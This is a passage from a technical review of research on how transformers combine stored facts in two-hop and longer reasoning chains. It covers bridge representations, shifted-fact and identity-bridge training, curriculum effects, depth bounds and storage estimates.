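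When the model completes (Stevie Wonder, mother), the lower layers retrieve Lula by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn the vector for Lula into the token for Lula. In the two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve only Stevie Wonder, so the upper layers have to look up his mother. Training on the single fact doesn't train the upper layers to do this lookup, however often the fact appears in the training text.

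The researchers support this with two experiments. In the first, they tested how well a single matrix W could predict the final vector from the vector at an earlier layer:

final vector ≈ W × earlier vector

For single facts, the linear fit was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards, so the upper layers do little more than a fixed conversion. For two-hop questions, the fit was clearly worse at layer 5. In the second experiment, stopping layers 6 to 8 from attending to the entity's position hardly affected single facts, but stopping them from attending to the bridge's position cut two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than the linear fit, which only describes the vectors, because blocking attention shows which information the model needs.

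### A missing fact or an unusable bridge

As argued in the previous section, an OOD fact fails as the second hop because the upper layers never stored it. The August 2026 diagnosis describes the same failure in a standard transformer. The upper layers can convert "Lula" into a token but can't get from Stevie Wonder to Lula, which means they lack that fact in the form the second hop requires. The diagnosis also explains why repeating the statement never helps. The lower layers already supply the answer, so the upper layers have nothing to learn. The upper layers can perform lookups, since they do so for ID facts.

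A competing explanation is that the upper layers store the second fact but can't use the bridge vector they receive. This does explain why OOD–ID questions fail in the second stage and work in the third. Their second fact is ID and the upper layers can already retrieve it, and the change between the stages is in the form of the bridge vector.

The bridge vector can't explain the failure on ID–OOD questions. The model reads left to right, so the vector at "singer" is exactly the same in (Superstition, singer, birthplace) and (Superstition, singer, mother). Yet if Stevie Wonder's birthplace is an ID fact and his mother an OOD fact, the model answers the first question and fails on the second. "Mother" also works as the second relation for other people. Since the bridge vector and the relation each work in other questions, the missing piece must be the link between them. The removal experiment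 supports this, because the model lost only the facts that had been withheld from the second position.

If so, adding the missing link should repair the failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the researchers did this by training layers 6 to 8 alone on the OOD facts after normal training. The input to these layers was pairs of layer-5 vectors that stood for the entity and the relation. They alternated this with rounds of normal training, and used no two-hop examples that contained OOD facts. Accuracy rose substantially on both ID–OOD and OOD–OOD questions within 7,750 steps.

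In a variant, they trained the upper four layers on all atomic facts, using the vectors that represent entities and relations when they first enter the model. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on ID–OOD questions, but fell to about 6% on OOD–ID questions and reached only about 4% on OOD–OOD questions. The extra training enabled the second hop but disrupted the first, so the two hops can fail independently.

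The form of the bridge matters more when an entity has never been a bridge in training. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained a GPT-2 on single facts with no two-hop examples. In terms of the running example, they then took the vector the model produces when it is about to answer "Stevie Wonder" and substituted it for the Stevie Wonder token in (Stevie Wonder, mother). The model couldn't name the mother, which means it didn't treat the entity as the same thing when it was an answer and when it was an input. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Unless training includes examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the entity's representations as an answer and as an input stay nearly at right angles, and two-hop reasoning fails.

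These experiments don't separate the two explanations, though, because the upper layers might lack the fact as well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes the storage problem by using a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice, so any fact available to the first hop is also available to the second. It trained the model on the atomic facts of two separate graphs with 500 entities each, but on two-hop examples from only one. The OOD questions came from the other graph, whose entities had never been bridges in training.

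The model recalled every atomic fact in a single pass through its layers. After the first pass of a two-hop question, it gave the right bridge a probability of essentially 1 on ID and OOD questions alike. But it correctly answered only 71.1% of the new ID questions and 8.3% of the OOD questions. An ordinary transformer with the same total number of layers but no sharing between them scored essentially 0% on the OOD questions.

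Fu and colleagues then changed the bridge vector between the two passes, without any further training:

new vector = (1 − α) × vector after the first pass + α × input vector of the entity it encodes

The input vector is the entity's token embedding, rescaled to a standard size. With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5, both ID and OOD accuracy approached 100%. No weights had changed, so the model already stored the facts, and the form of the bridge had prevented it from using them. The cosine similarity between the bridge and input vectors would have been a poor predictor of this, since it differed little between ID questions (0.33) and OOD questions (0.27) compared with the gap in accuracy.

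The two explanations are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on the model and on how the facts were split. In a standard transformer whose bridge entities have some ID facts, the missing fact is enough to cause the failure. When layers share their facts, the form of the bridge is the main obstacle, at least for entities that have never been bridges.

Making each repair alone in a standard transformer tested on such entities could separate the explanations. One model would get the OOD facts in its upper layers but keep its bridge vectors unchanged, and another would get corrected bridge vectors but no new facts. If only storage is at fault, the first repair should suffice and the second should achieve nothing. If both are at fault, neither repair should work without the other. The closest existing evidence is an experiment in which Venuto and Venuto showed a standard model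 the OOD facts, but not the ID facts, in the second-hop position, and it still failed on OOD questions. They suggest that the model needs the ID facts to connect the new format to the combinations it has already learned. But they didn't check which layers stored the extra facts, so a storage failure remains possible.

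## Changing the training text instead of the model

The repair in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* acted on vectors inside the model, so anyone who applies it must first find the layers where the second hop takes place. Adding sentences to a training set is simpler. Writing two-hop examples for every fact would take too many sentences, so this approach is practical only if examples about some facts can teach a standard transformer to combine others that it has only seen stated. One thorough attempt with invented biographies failed, but another on a small graph succeeded once the researchers showed the model every fact in a second form.

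### 100,000 invented people, half of them held out

Karmim and colleagues found that their GPT-2 could recall single facts about invented people but not combine them, and they tried to fix this by adding training text. Each of the 100,000 people has eight facts: a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject studied, an employer, a city of work, a friend and an enemy. They trained the model on five paraphrases of each person's biography, with the facts in varying order.

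The researchers split the people into two halves of 50,000. Each person's friends and enemies come from their own half, so no reasoning chain includes people from both. The model trained only on biographies for the held-out half, and on biographies plus extra text in one of nine formats for the exposed half.

The formats differ in two main ways. Some use English sentences, and others use RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard notation that writes facts as subject, relation and object. Some name the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", while others leave it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Two-hop text filled 70% or slightly more of each training batch in every format that included it.

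Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on single-fact and two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people. They repeated the procedure with a model of the same size built like Llama 3.

| Extra text about the exposed half | Two-hop, exposed people (GPT-2) | Two-hop, exposed people (Llama-style) | Single facts, held-out people (GPT-2) | Two-hop, held-out people (both models) |
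| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDF, single facts only | 1% | 0% | 97% | 0–1% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 69% | 75% | 1–2% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| RDF, bridge left out | 71% | 77% | 40% | 1% |
| RDF, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| RDF, both versions | 69% | 74% | 48% | 1% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 58% | 79% | 1% |
| Sentences and RDF, both versions | 76% | 78% | 82% | 1% |
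| All of the above | 71% | 77% | 80% | 1% |

No format helped with the held-out people. Some rows are weak evidence of this, because the extra text crowded out the biographies and the model lost many single facts about the held-out half. The Llama-style model gives clearer evidence, because after training on RDF text that left out the bridge, it still correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only 1% of the two-hop questions.

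Larger models did no better when trained only on the plain biographies. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions about held-out people. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, didn't help either. The model reached 99% on two-hop questions about the half of the people it was fine-tuned on, but its recall of single facts about the other half fell from 93% to 1%.

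### Why naming the bridge did not help

Training text that spelled out both steps, on its own, left two-hop accuracy at 2%, even for the people whose two-hop questions the model saw in fine-tuning.

In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", the model first has to predict "Delia Crane" from "Marcus Halloway's friend", and then her birth city, "Ashford", after reading her name. Each prediction requires only one fact about a person the text has already named. Training on such sentences teaches the model to write down the bridge (here, Delia Crane) before continuing, which is chain of thought.

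When the text leaves out the bridge, the model must either retrieve the friend internally or memorise the whole conclusion to predict "Ashford" after "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in". Karmim and colleagues similarly argue that text that names the bridge encourages direct associations, while text without it better matches the test.

They had hoped the two versions would reinforce each other. Adding sentences that named the bridge raised GPT-2 from 54% to 68% but lowered the Llama-style model from 69% to 58%. In RDF, both models did slightly worse with the mixture. Mixing also cut the text that left out the bridge from 70% of each batch to 35%, so these runs can't separate the effect of adding sentences that name the bridge from the effect of having less text that leaves it out.

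### How much the exposed people prove

Much of the 76% score on new questions about exposed people may come from recall rather than from joining facts. The researchers kept these questions out of fine-tuning but not out of pretraining. The pretraining text may already have stated that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, in which case the model only had to turn a stored statement into an answer. For the invented graph, by contrast, no training text states the answer to an ID question.

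Other results support this. Every two-hop question goes through a friend or an enemy, yet even in the best format GPT-2 could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. That alone isn't decisive, because Ye and colleagues found that a model can use a bridge it can't name. But Karmim and colleagues also measured two-hop accuracy on just the questions where the model got both parts right. A model that joins the two facts should do better on these questions than on the rest. In all six formats that worked for exposed people, GPT-2 did worse on them, by 5 to 24 percentage points.

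In the best format, single-fact accuracy is 99% in the main results, but the breakdown by type of fact can't average more than about 86%. The two figures must come from different measurements, which may also explain part of the gap between overall and conditional accuracy. Even so, the researchers conclude that the extra text created associations specific to certain people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

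### Showing every fact where the second hop is read

Venuto and Venuto returned to the invented graph and to the standard 8-layer model of Wang and colleagues. They started from the finding that a fact works as a second hop only if the model has met it there in training. Instead of writing two-hop examples for the uncombined facts, they repeated each fact with a placeholder token in front of it:

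| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single fact | Stevie Wonder | mother | | Lula |
| Same fact, shifted | placeholder | Stevie Wonder | mother | Lula |
| Two-hop example | Superstition | singer | mother | Lula |

The shifted fact puts the Stevie Wonder token at position 2, where the model forms the bridge in the two-hop example, and "mother" at position 3, as in that example. It contains no first hop and no new information, and the model is never trained to predict the placeholder.

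Their main graph has 200 entities and 4,000 facts, 5% of them uncombined. At φ = 12.6, the original training set holds about 52,000 examples, and the shifted facts add only 4,000. The number of added examples grows with the number of facts rather than the number of combinations, which is already 80,000 in this small graph.

Accuracy on OOD questions stayed near zero without the shifted facts, but with them it rose after a grokking delay and reached 100%. A graph of this size has only about 200 questions that join two uncombined facts, but blind guessing would get about one of them right, so chance can't explain the result.

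The researchers then removed parts of the recipe one at a time:

- **Shifted facts for uncombined facts only.** When only the OOD facts appeared in shifted form, OOD accuracy did not rise.
- **Shifted facts for some uncombined facts.** When all ID facts but only some OOD facts appeared in shifted form, the model answered only some OOD questions.
- **No two-hop examples.** When every fact appeared in shifted form but the model saw no two-hop examples, it failed on ID and OOD questions alike.

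Venuto and Venuto suggest that the model learns to use the same lookup for a shifted ID fact and the second half of a two-hop example, and then applies it to shifted OOD facts. If the shifted format contains only OOD facts, nothing connects that format to two-hop questions, and the model can answer the shifted examples by a separate route.

It is unclear why shifted examples would make the upper layers store facts. The lower layers can already recall every fact, and in a shifted example they have both the entity and the relation from the start, so they could answer it alone. One possible reason they don't is that position 3 appears in the original training set only in two-hop examples, where the lower layers learn to pass the second relation upwards unchanged. They may treat shifted facts the same way, so that the upper layers have to answer them. This is a guess, because the researchers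 did not trace which layers recalled the shifted facts.

The partial result is consistent with the model having to learn each second-hop fact separately. If so, its correct answers should be those whose second fact appeared in shifted form, and breaking down the answers by fact could confirm this. The method would then not help with a fact that a developer forgot to shift.

The evidence is weaker on the full graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. With the same number of training steps, OOD accuracy began to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the gap, but lacked the computing power to test this. Shifting only some of the OOD facts had partly worked on the small graph but didn't work at all on the large one. They attribute the difference to density, since each entity in the small graph has a fact for all 20 relations,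 while each entity in the large graph has facts for only 20 of 200. Training time could also explain it.

### The identity bridge

Lin and colleagues made a smaller addition to the training text. For each bridge entity, they added one example that maps the entity to itself, such as Stevie Wonder → Stevie Wonder, and called this an identity bridge. They wanted their GPT-2 to treat an entity as the same thing whether it is an answer or an input. The training set contained no two-hop examples, so every two-hop question was new.

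In the simplest version of the task, with one relation for the first hop and one for the second, accuracy on two-hop questions went to nearly 100%. The researchers traced how this happens in a simplified one-layer model where each token contributes a row of scores, one score for each possible answer, and the model adds the rows:

scores(Superstition, singer, mother) = row(Superstition) + row(singer) + row(mother)

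1. Stevie Wonder's row must give a high score to Stevie Wonder, because of the identity example, and to Lula, because of the fact about his mother.
2. Superstition's row must give a high score to Stevie Wonder, because of the fact about the singer.
3. Training favours weights in which rows share as few distinct patterns as possible. The cheapest way to meet the first two demands is for Superstition's row to reuse the pattern of Stevie Wonder's row, including the high score for Lula.
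4. The relations only choose the kind of answer. "Singer" raises the scores of all singers and "mother" those of all mothers. In the two-hop question the mothers come out ahead, and Lula has the highest score among them.

Without the identity example, training does not push Stevie Wonder's row to score Stevie Wonder highly. The two rows then share no pattern, so the model does not learn to associate the song with Lula. Lin and colleagues proved both parts of this for the simplified model, given enough entities and a technical assumption about the solution that training reaches.

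In this account, the model has learned a direct link from the song to the singer's mother and never looks up Stevie Wonder. It would also give Lula as the mother of "Superstition" if the question left out the singer. The researchers fine-tuned large pretrained models on single facts, then looked for the same kind of link using prompts that skip the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of" with no mention of an author. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct two-hop answer on these prompts, most clearly for questions the models had newly learned to answer. This shows that the direct link forms alongside the correct answers, but not that the models rely on it when given the full question.

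*Feature Resemblance* reaches a similar account from the theory of analogy. In its simplified model, two entities that share one attribute develop similar vectors, and other attributes then transfer between them. With an identity example, "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder both lead to the answer "Stevie Wonder", so they share an attribute, and the fact about his mother can transfer to the song. The transfer works if training teaches the shared attribute before the one to be transferred. In the reverse order, the model fits all its training data but transfers nothing. For two-hop questions, this would mean teaching first hops and identity examples before second-hop facts, although the researchers proved the result for analogies in general, not for a real training corpus.

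A direct link becomes less useful as the number of first relations grows. If "Superstition" has a singer, a producer and an engineer, each with a mother, a link from the song to "mother" leads to three women, and the model has to choose between them. Lin and colleagues raised the number of first relations from one to nine while keeping a single second relation. Accuracy fell steadily in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma, and the standard GPT-2 declined along with the simplified model. That similarity is their main evidence that GPT-2 uses the same kind of shortcut.

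Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the lost accuracy. In these models, the vector for "Superstition, singer" also moved closer to the one for Stevie Wonder, which could mean that they had begun to retrieve the bridge. The evidence for this second route is weaker because it comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of a few examples.

The identity bridge did not help in the harder world of Venuto and Venuto, where any of 20 relations can occur at either hop. They trained a model on identity examples but no two-hop examples. It fitted its training set but scored zero on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. They call this an adaptation of the idea, not an exact replication. The experiment also leaves open whether identity examples would help a model that sees two-hop examples for other facts.

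### Adding combined facts to Wikipedia questions

*Grokking in the Wild* left the form of the facts unchanged and raised φ instead. It used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, in which φ is about 0.5, far below any value that Wang and colleagues tested. A large language model wrote further facts and questions in the same style. For questions that chain two facts, this increased the atomic facts from 200 to 800 and the combined facts from 100 to 5,000, giving a φ of 6.25. For questions that compare two entities, φ reached 8.

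They then trained an 8-layer GPT-2 from scratch on facts written as short triples, for up to 300,000 steps. These are the best results of three runs:

| Type of question | φ after additions | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy without additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | 8 | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Chaining two facts | 6.25 | 93% | 7% | 3% |

The paper's headline figure of 95–100% comes from the comparisons, which don't require a second copy of each fact. On chained questions, the extra text helped the model combine facts it had seen in other combinations, but it barely improved results for facts it hadn't. Raising φ on the invented graph had the same limit.

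The researchers also report that even factually wrong synthetic examples could improve reasoning, because they force the model to rely on relations between facts instead of memorised answers. The researchers didn't measure how much wrong information the model learned, and they name this as a risk for uses such as medicine and law.

### What the held-out people lacked

The biographies and the small graph differ in so many ways that no one can read the cause of success straight off the comparison:

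| | Biographies | Small graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which facts stay uncombined | All facts about half of the people | A random 5% of facts, about entities that also appear in combinations |
| Combined facts per atomic fact | At most 2 | 12.6 |
| Uncombined facts also shown in second-hop form | No | Yes |
| How entities appear | Names in English text or RDF | One token each |
| Accuracy on uncombined facts | 0–2% | 100% |

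The second-hop form has the best evidence behind it. On the small graph, the model failed without it and succeeded with it, with everything else unchanged. In all nine formats, the two-hop text was only about other people, so the held-out people had nothing comparable. Nobody has tried such a form on the biographies, so the claim that it would have been enough for the model to succeed on the held-out people is an inference.

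The shifted format might not have been enough, because it helps only if the model has already learned to join facts, as the run without two-hop examples showed, and the biographies may never have taught that. Karmim and colleagues describe their mixture as deliberately favourable because 70% of each batch was two-hop text, but that figure measures how often the model read such text, not how many different combinations it saw. Only friends and enemies lead from one person to another, so a person's eight facts yield just 16 two-hop conclusions, and φ can't exceed 2. If stored items are counted as they were for the invented graph, memorising all of these conclusions takes only a third more storage than the two-zone circuit, so training favours the circuit only weakly. The model also read its training text about 100 to 350 times, depending on the format, compared with about 1,100 times for Wang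 and colleagues' model at φ = 7.2.

More combinations alone would probably not have solved the problem. When Zhang and Chen doubled the number of two-hop sentences in their two-graph world, from two per atomic fact to four, the standard transformer still failed on OOD questions. The failure on chained questions in *Grokking in the Wild* suggests the same.

Splitting by person also makes the biographies a harder test. On the small graph, an entity with one uncombined fact has on average 19 other facts that do appear in combinations, so the model has often used that entity as a bridge in training. A held-out person has never been a bridge, and the looped transformer of Fu and colleagues failed on such entities because the bridge vector had the wrong form. The shifted format might also correct that form, since it puts the entity's own token where the bridge would be, but this can't be tested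 on the small graph.

The training objective may matter too, since the biography models learned to predict every token and not just the answer. Zhang and Chen tested this in a looped transformer they had designed to pass the bridge on as a token. It ended with 99% accuracy on OOD questions when trained only on answers, but when trained on every token it peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. Their standard transformer failed either way, so the objective can't be the main cause of the failure on the biographies, but it could make any working remedy less effective.

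Shifting facts to different positions is unlikely to help the biography models. The placeholder works by moving a fact from positions 1 and 2 to positions 2 and 3, in a setting where every example is two or three tokens long. The biography models read passages of up to 512 tokens, where a name can appear almost anywhere, and they encode position through the distances between tokens. Shifting a biography by one token would therefore change very little. An English equivalent of the placeholder would have to imitate the model's state when it has retrieved a friend but not named her, without stating a conclusion about her. Venuto and Venuto expect this to be harder in larger models, where the two stages may be spread over many layers and difficult to locate.

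Two experiments would narrow this down. One would split the small graph by entity instead of by fact, so that some entities are never bridges, and then add the shifted facts for all of them. The other would give the people in the biographies more relations to one another, which would raise φ, and test the held-out half with and without statements in second-hop form. If the first experiment failed, the remedy would work only for entities the model already uses as bridges and could not help with people or places that a corpus mentions only in isolated statements.

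## Longer chains and their cost in data, depth and storage

A standard transformer can answer new two-hop questions once its training text has used each fact in some combination, at the same position in the chain as in the question. Longer chains are harder even then. Yao and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch could learn to answer three-hop and four-hop questions in a single pass, but each extra hop took about ten times as many training questions.

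### Ten times as many questions for each hop

Yao and colleagues invented 500 people, arranged in five levels of 100, and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "mentor". For each relation, one fact links a person to a random person one level up. The training text contains a profile listing each person's facts ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and questions with answers, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" All questions start from the 100 people at the bottom, so a four-hop question ends at the top.

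The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights to predict every token. For each number of hops, they enlarged the training set until the model answered more than 80% of new questions correctly, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 × 20² = 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
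| 3 | 100 × 20³ = 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 100 × 20⁴ = 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each additional hop requires ten times as many training questions, but these make up half as large a share of all possible questions. The model works out one new answer per training question with two hops and seven with four.

All the test questions were in-distribution, joining facts the model had already seen in other combinations. With 20,000 training questions, each fact in use appeared in ten of them on average, whatever the length of the chain. With that many questions, the model reached 99.9% accuracy on two hops but only 2.5% on three and 2.0% on four. Four-hop accuracy was still only 6.3% with a million training questions, but reached 100% with two million. Counting only the facts that questions can use, φ had to be about 5 for two hops, 33 for three and 250 for four.

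The tenfold figure is approximate. Yao and colleagues tried training sets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 times the first size, so three hops need between 5 and 10 times as many questions as two, and four hops between 50 and 100 times. They didn't try fewer than 20,000 questions for two hops, which may be more than that task needs. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, the requirement rose from 4,000 questions to 20,000 and then 80,000. In both worlds, each extra hop multiplied the requirement by roughly half the number of relations. Two worlds are too few to generalise from confidently, but the pattern suggests that the requirement would grow faster if each person had more relations.

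Some of the smaller training sets might have been enough with much longer training. These runs lasted 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the larger four-hop task, whereas the model of Wang and colleagues took roughly 700,000 steps to master its two-hop questions. More data also made learning faster. With 400,000 three-hop questions, accuracy reached 100% by step 5,000, when a model trained on 200,000 was still at about 10%.

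### Why the cost grows so fast

A longer chain has more facts to join and many more possible sequences of relations. To separate these effects, Yao and colleagues built variants of the four-hop task that allowed only some relations in the first two hops. With one relation allowed at each of those hops, the chain is still four facts long, but there are only 100 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task. The model learned this variant from 20,000 questions. As the researchers allowed more relations, the required training set grew rapidly. They conclude that the amount of training data needed depends much more on the number of relation combinations than on the number of facts to join.

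Success on the easiest variant is limited evidence that a model can follow longer chains, because it may have learned a shorter one. If the first two relations never change, each person at the bottom leads to exactly one person two levels up, so the model can store 100 direct links instead of doing two lookups.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation for the growth and an exception to it. If a model stores each fact as a separate association and training never rewards a correct intermediate step, the model gets no useful signal until it has the whole chain right. The time needed to find the solution should then grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

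The exception comes from a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. The model memorised every link in its weights, then had to name the whole path from the root to a given endpoint. The first step is the hard part, because choosing the right branch means tracing the path back from its end. The researchers trained the model on some paths and tested it on others, for which it had seen only the individual links. This test is stricter than Yao and colleagues', because no training example had combined those links, and the model passed it even on very large graphs.

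Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the vectors the model learned for the points of the graph. Points that were closer together in the graph had more similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. The model could therefore pick the branch nearest to the endpoint, in effect in one step instead of many. They call this geometric memory. It suits a graph with a single kind of link, where the model only has to compare distances. When 20 relations lead to random people, distance can't distinguish someone's instructor from their mentor, so the result probably doesn't carry over to the questions in the table.

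### Teaching short chains first

Real training text would contain short chains as well as long ones, so Yao and colleagues tested whether short ones help. In one version, they mixed two-hop and three-hop questions into the four-hop training set. In the other, called curriculum learning, they trained on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. Both versions used the same questions and the same total number of steps. They also excluded test questions that contained a shorter training question, so that the model couldn't reuse a memorised part.

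| Questions of the target length needed | Target length only | Mixed | Curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three hops | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Four hops | 2 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

The curriculum cut the number of four-hop questions by a factor of 20. The total saving is smaller because the model also trained on 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, which brings the total to 232,000, about a ninth of the two million needed without the curriculum. For three hops, the total is 72,000 instead of 200,000. The number of questions needed still grows with each hop, but more slowly.

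The researchers attribute the saving to the order in which the model builds its lookups. Without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three hops appeared together at around step 17,000. With a curriculum, the model built the first lookup in the first stage and added later ones on top of it. This order doesn't explain why the same short questions helped so little when mixed in. In the smaller world, though, mixing halved the number of four-hop questions needed.

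### One more layer for each hop

Yao and colleagues examined how the model that had learned from two million four-hop questions follows a chain. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's vectors while its weights stay fixed, to identify the person reached at each hop. The probes could identify all four people only at the last position, just before the answer. This is partly because the relations come first in each question and the starting person comes last, so no earlier position can hold a bridge.

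They then used activation patching, the same kind of test as causal tracing. One layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the last position with one from a question that differed only in the person reached at one of the hops. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in later layers. The model therefore worked through the chain in order, from lower layers to higher ones, and its answer depended on each bridge.

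If each lookup needs its own layers, shallow models should fail on long chains. The researchers checked this in the smaller world, with training sets large enough for the 12-layer model:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The model needed three layers to exceed 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five layers on four hops. The two-layer results don't follow this pattern, perhaps because the four-hop training set was four times as large as the three-hop one.

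Yao and colleagues also proved that depth has to grow with the number of hops. For a transformer with L layers, H attention heads per layer, and vectors of d numbers with p bits each, answering every k-hop question correctly requires

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

The proof counts how much information about the relations can reach the end of the question:

1. The relations come before the starting person, so the vectors at their positions can't depend on who that person is.
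2. The last four tokens, from the person's name onwards, learn about the relations only through attention. Each head in each layer passes at most one vector to each of them, which makes 4 × L × H × d × p bits in total.
3. These bits have to distinguish all the different overall mappings that a chain of k relations can produce. For a suitably chosen pair of relations there are at least 1.5ᵏ mappings, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits.
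4. So 4LHdp must be at least k/2, which gives the formula.

The theorem assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting person, though it may depend on the relations, and that k is at most the number of entities minus two. It covers the worst case, since some relations allow shortcuts. With "spouse", for instance, two hops lead back to the starting person. The researchers leave open whether the assumption about attention can be dropped.

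The minimum depth given by the formula is very low. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the formula for any chain in these experiments. The theorem shows that if width, precision and the number of heads stay fixed, depth must eventually grow in proportion to k. The evidence for one extra layer per hop comes from the experiment with shallow models, not from the theorem.

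Ravfogel and colleagues give two designs, one that looks up one fact per layer and one that stores every answer in the entity's vector. By counting the different sets of facts a model must be able to represent, they prove that these depth or storage requirements are close to unavoidable. If the vectors are very short, the attention and MLP weights must hold the facts. The weights are free of this requirement only once the vectors are long enough to hold every k-hop answer. The proof does not settle what happens at intermediate lengths.

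They also trained one-layer models on 2,048 entities, with up to 16 relations and four hops. Accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased, because a single layer can't do successive lookups. Models that wrote down each bridge entity were nearly perfect even on the hardest setting. Each written entity gives the model a new vector to read from, so it only has to do one hop at a time. A looped transformer instead reuses its layers, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* tests whether it can follow chains longer than any in training.

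### Measuring how often a model stores each fact

If lookups happen in successive layers, a fact that can occur at any hop needs a copy for each hop. The world used by Yao and colleagues needs no extra copies because all questions start at the bottom level. A fact about someone on the second level is only needed at the second hop, so one copy in the right layers is enough. In a world without levels, Ravfogel and colleagues' design, which looks up one fact per layer, would store every fact once for each of the k hops, because each layer needs an MLP wide enough to hold them all.

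Johnston and colleagues estimated the number of copies for two hops without examining the model's layers. Their measure is information content, in bits. Naming one person out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A model that is certain of the right answer holds all 10. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one quarter still lacks 2 bits, so it holds 8. Summed over all facts:

information held = bits needed to specify the facts − bits the model still lacks

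The bits the model lacks are its total loss, the quantity that training reduces. Earlier work had found that well-trained transformers hold at most about 2 bits per weight. For two-hop questions, the bits needed depend on how the model finds its answers:

bits needed = names + c × facts

If the model can use the same stored fact at either hop, c is 1. If it needs a separate copy for each hop, c is 2. If it memorises every two-hop answer separately, c is the number of relations, which was 17 in the main experiments. The researchers could then check which value of c gave results compatible with 2 bits per weight.

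They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million weights on questions about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Assuming two copies of each fact (c = 2) fitted the results far better than the other two values did, with the information held coming close to the 2-bit limit and then levelling off. Models that wrote out the intermediate answer learned more than they could have if they had stored two copies, and nearly as much as one copy would allow. So answering in one pass takes about twice as much storage as recalling the same facts one at a time.

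This estimate relies on the 2-bit limit, but the researchers measured only about 1.6 bits for single facts in the same setup, and they say the fit isn't conclusive. Linear probes didn't support it either, since the bridge was no easier to read in models that had learned to combine facts than in models that had memorised their answers. Better support comes from tests that withheld one component, such as a person in the first position or a fact in the second, from all two-hop training questions. The models were still trained on every fact in single-fact questions, but they answered none of the two-hop questions that needed the withheld component, as expected if they stored two copies of the facts.

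Small models can also get stuck before they learn to combine facts. In one variant, the researchers reduced the relations from 17 to 4 but kept ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. With fewer distinct two-hop questions, each came up 2.5 times as often as each single-fact question. The models used up their capacity memorising separate two-hop answers, barely learned the single facts and got no new two-hop questions right. Combining facts would have taken less capacity, but the models would first have had to lose answers they had memorised.

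Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that storage grows in proportion to the number of weights. They tuned the training settings for each model and let it read the facts up to 40,000 times. In one-layer models, the vector length needed to memorise sets of 45 to almost 50,000 random facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Adding layers helped less than lengthening the vectors. With vectors of 8 numbers, the results are compatible with capacity growing by about 57% each time the number of layers doubles.

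This contradicts the double-storage estimate less directly than it seems to. Basareh and colleagues made every entity a single token with its own vector, so the table of vectors grows with the number of entities and can take up much of the storage. Johnston and colleagues gave people names made of several tokens from a vocabulary of 3,000, so no entry in the table belongs to one person. Most names in ordinary text also consist of several tokens. Basareh and colleagues also found that models could memorise more when some facts followed from two others, which is evidence that transformers can use such regularities to save space, but they measured this on facts the models had trained on, not on new conclusions.

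### Whether larger models combine facts better

In experiments that control the training text, extra size stops helping quite early, although more storage should at least make room for a second copy of each fact. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained Llama-style models of many sizes on knowledge graphs that follow rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather. The models then had to choose, from ten options, the entity missing from an unstated conclusion. Once a model was large enough for its graph, a larger one did no better, even at its best point in training. With prolonged training, the larger models got worse on new conclusions while their loss on the training facts kept falling. The same happened on FB15K-237, a graph of 310,116 real facts.

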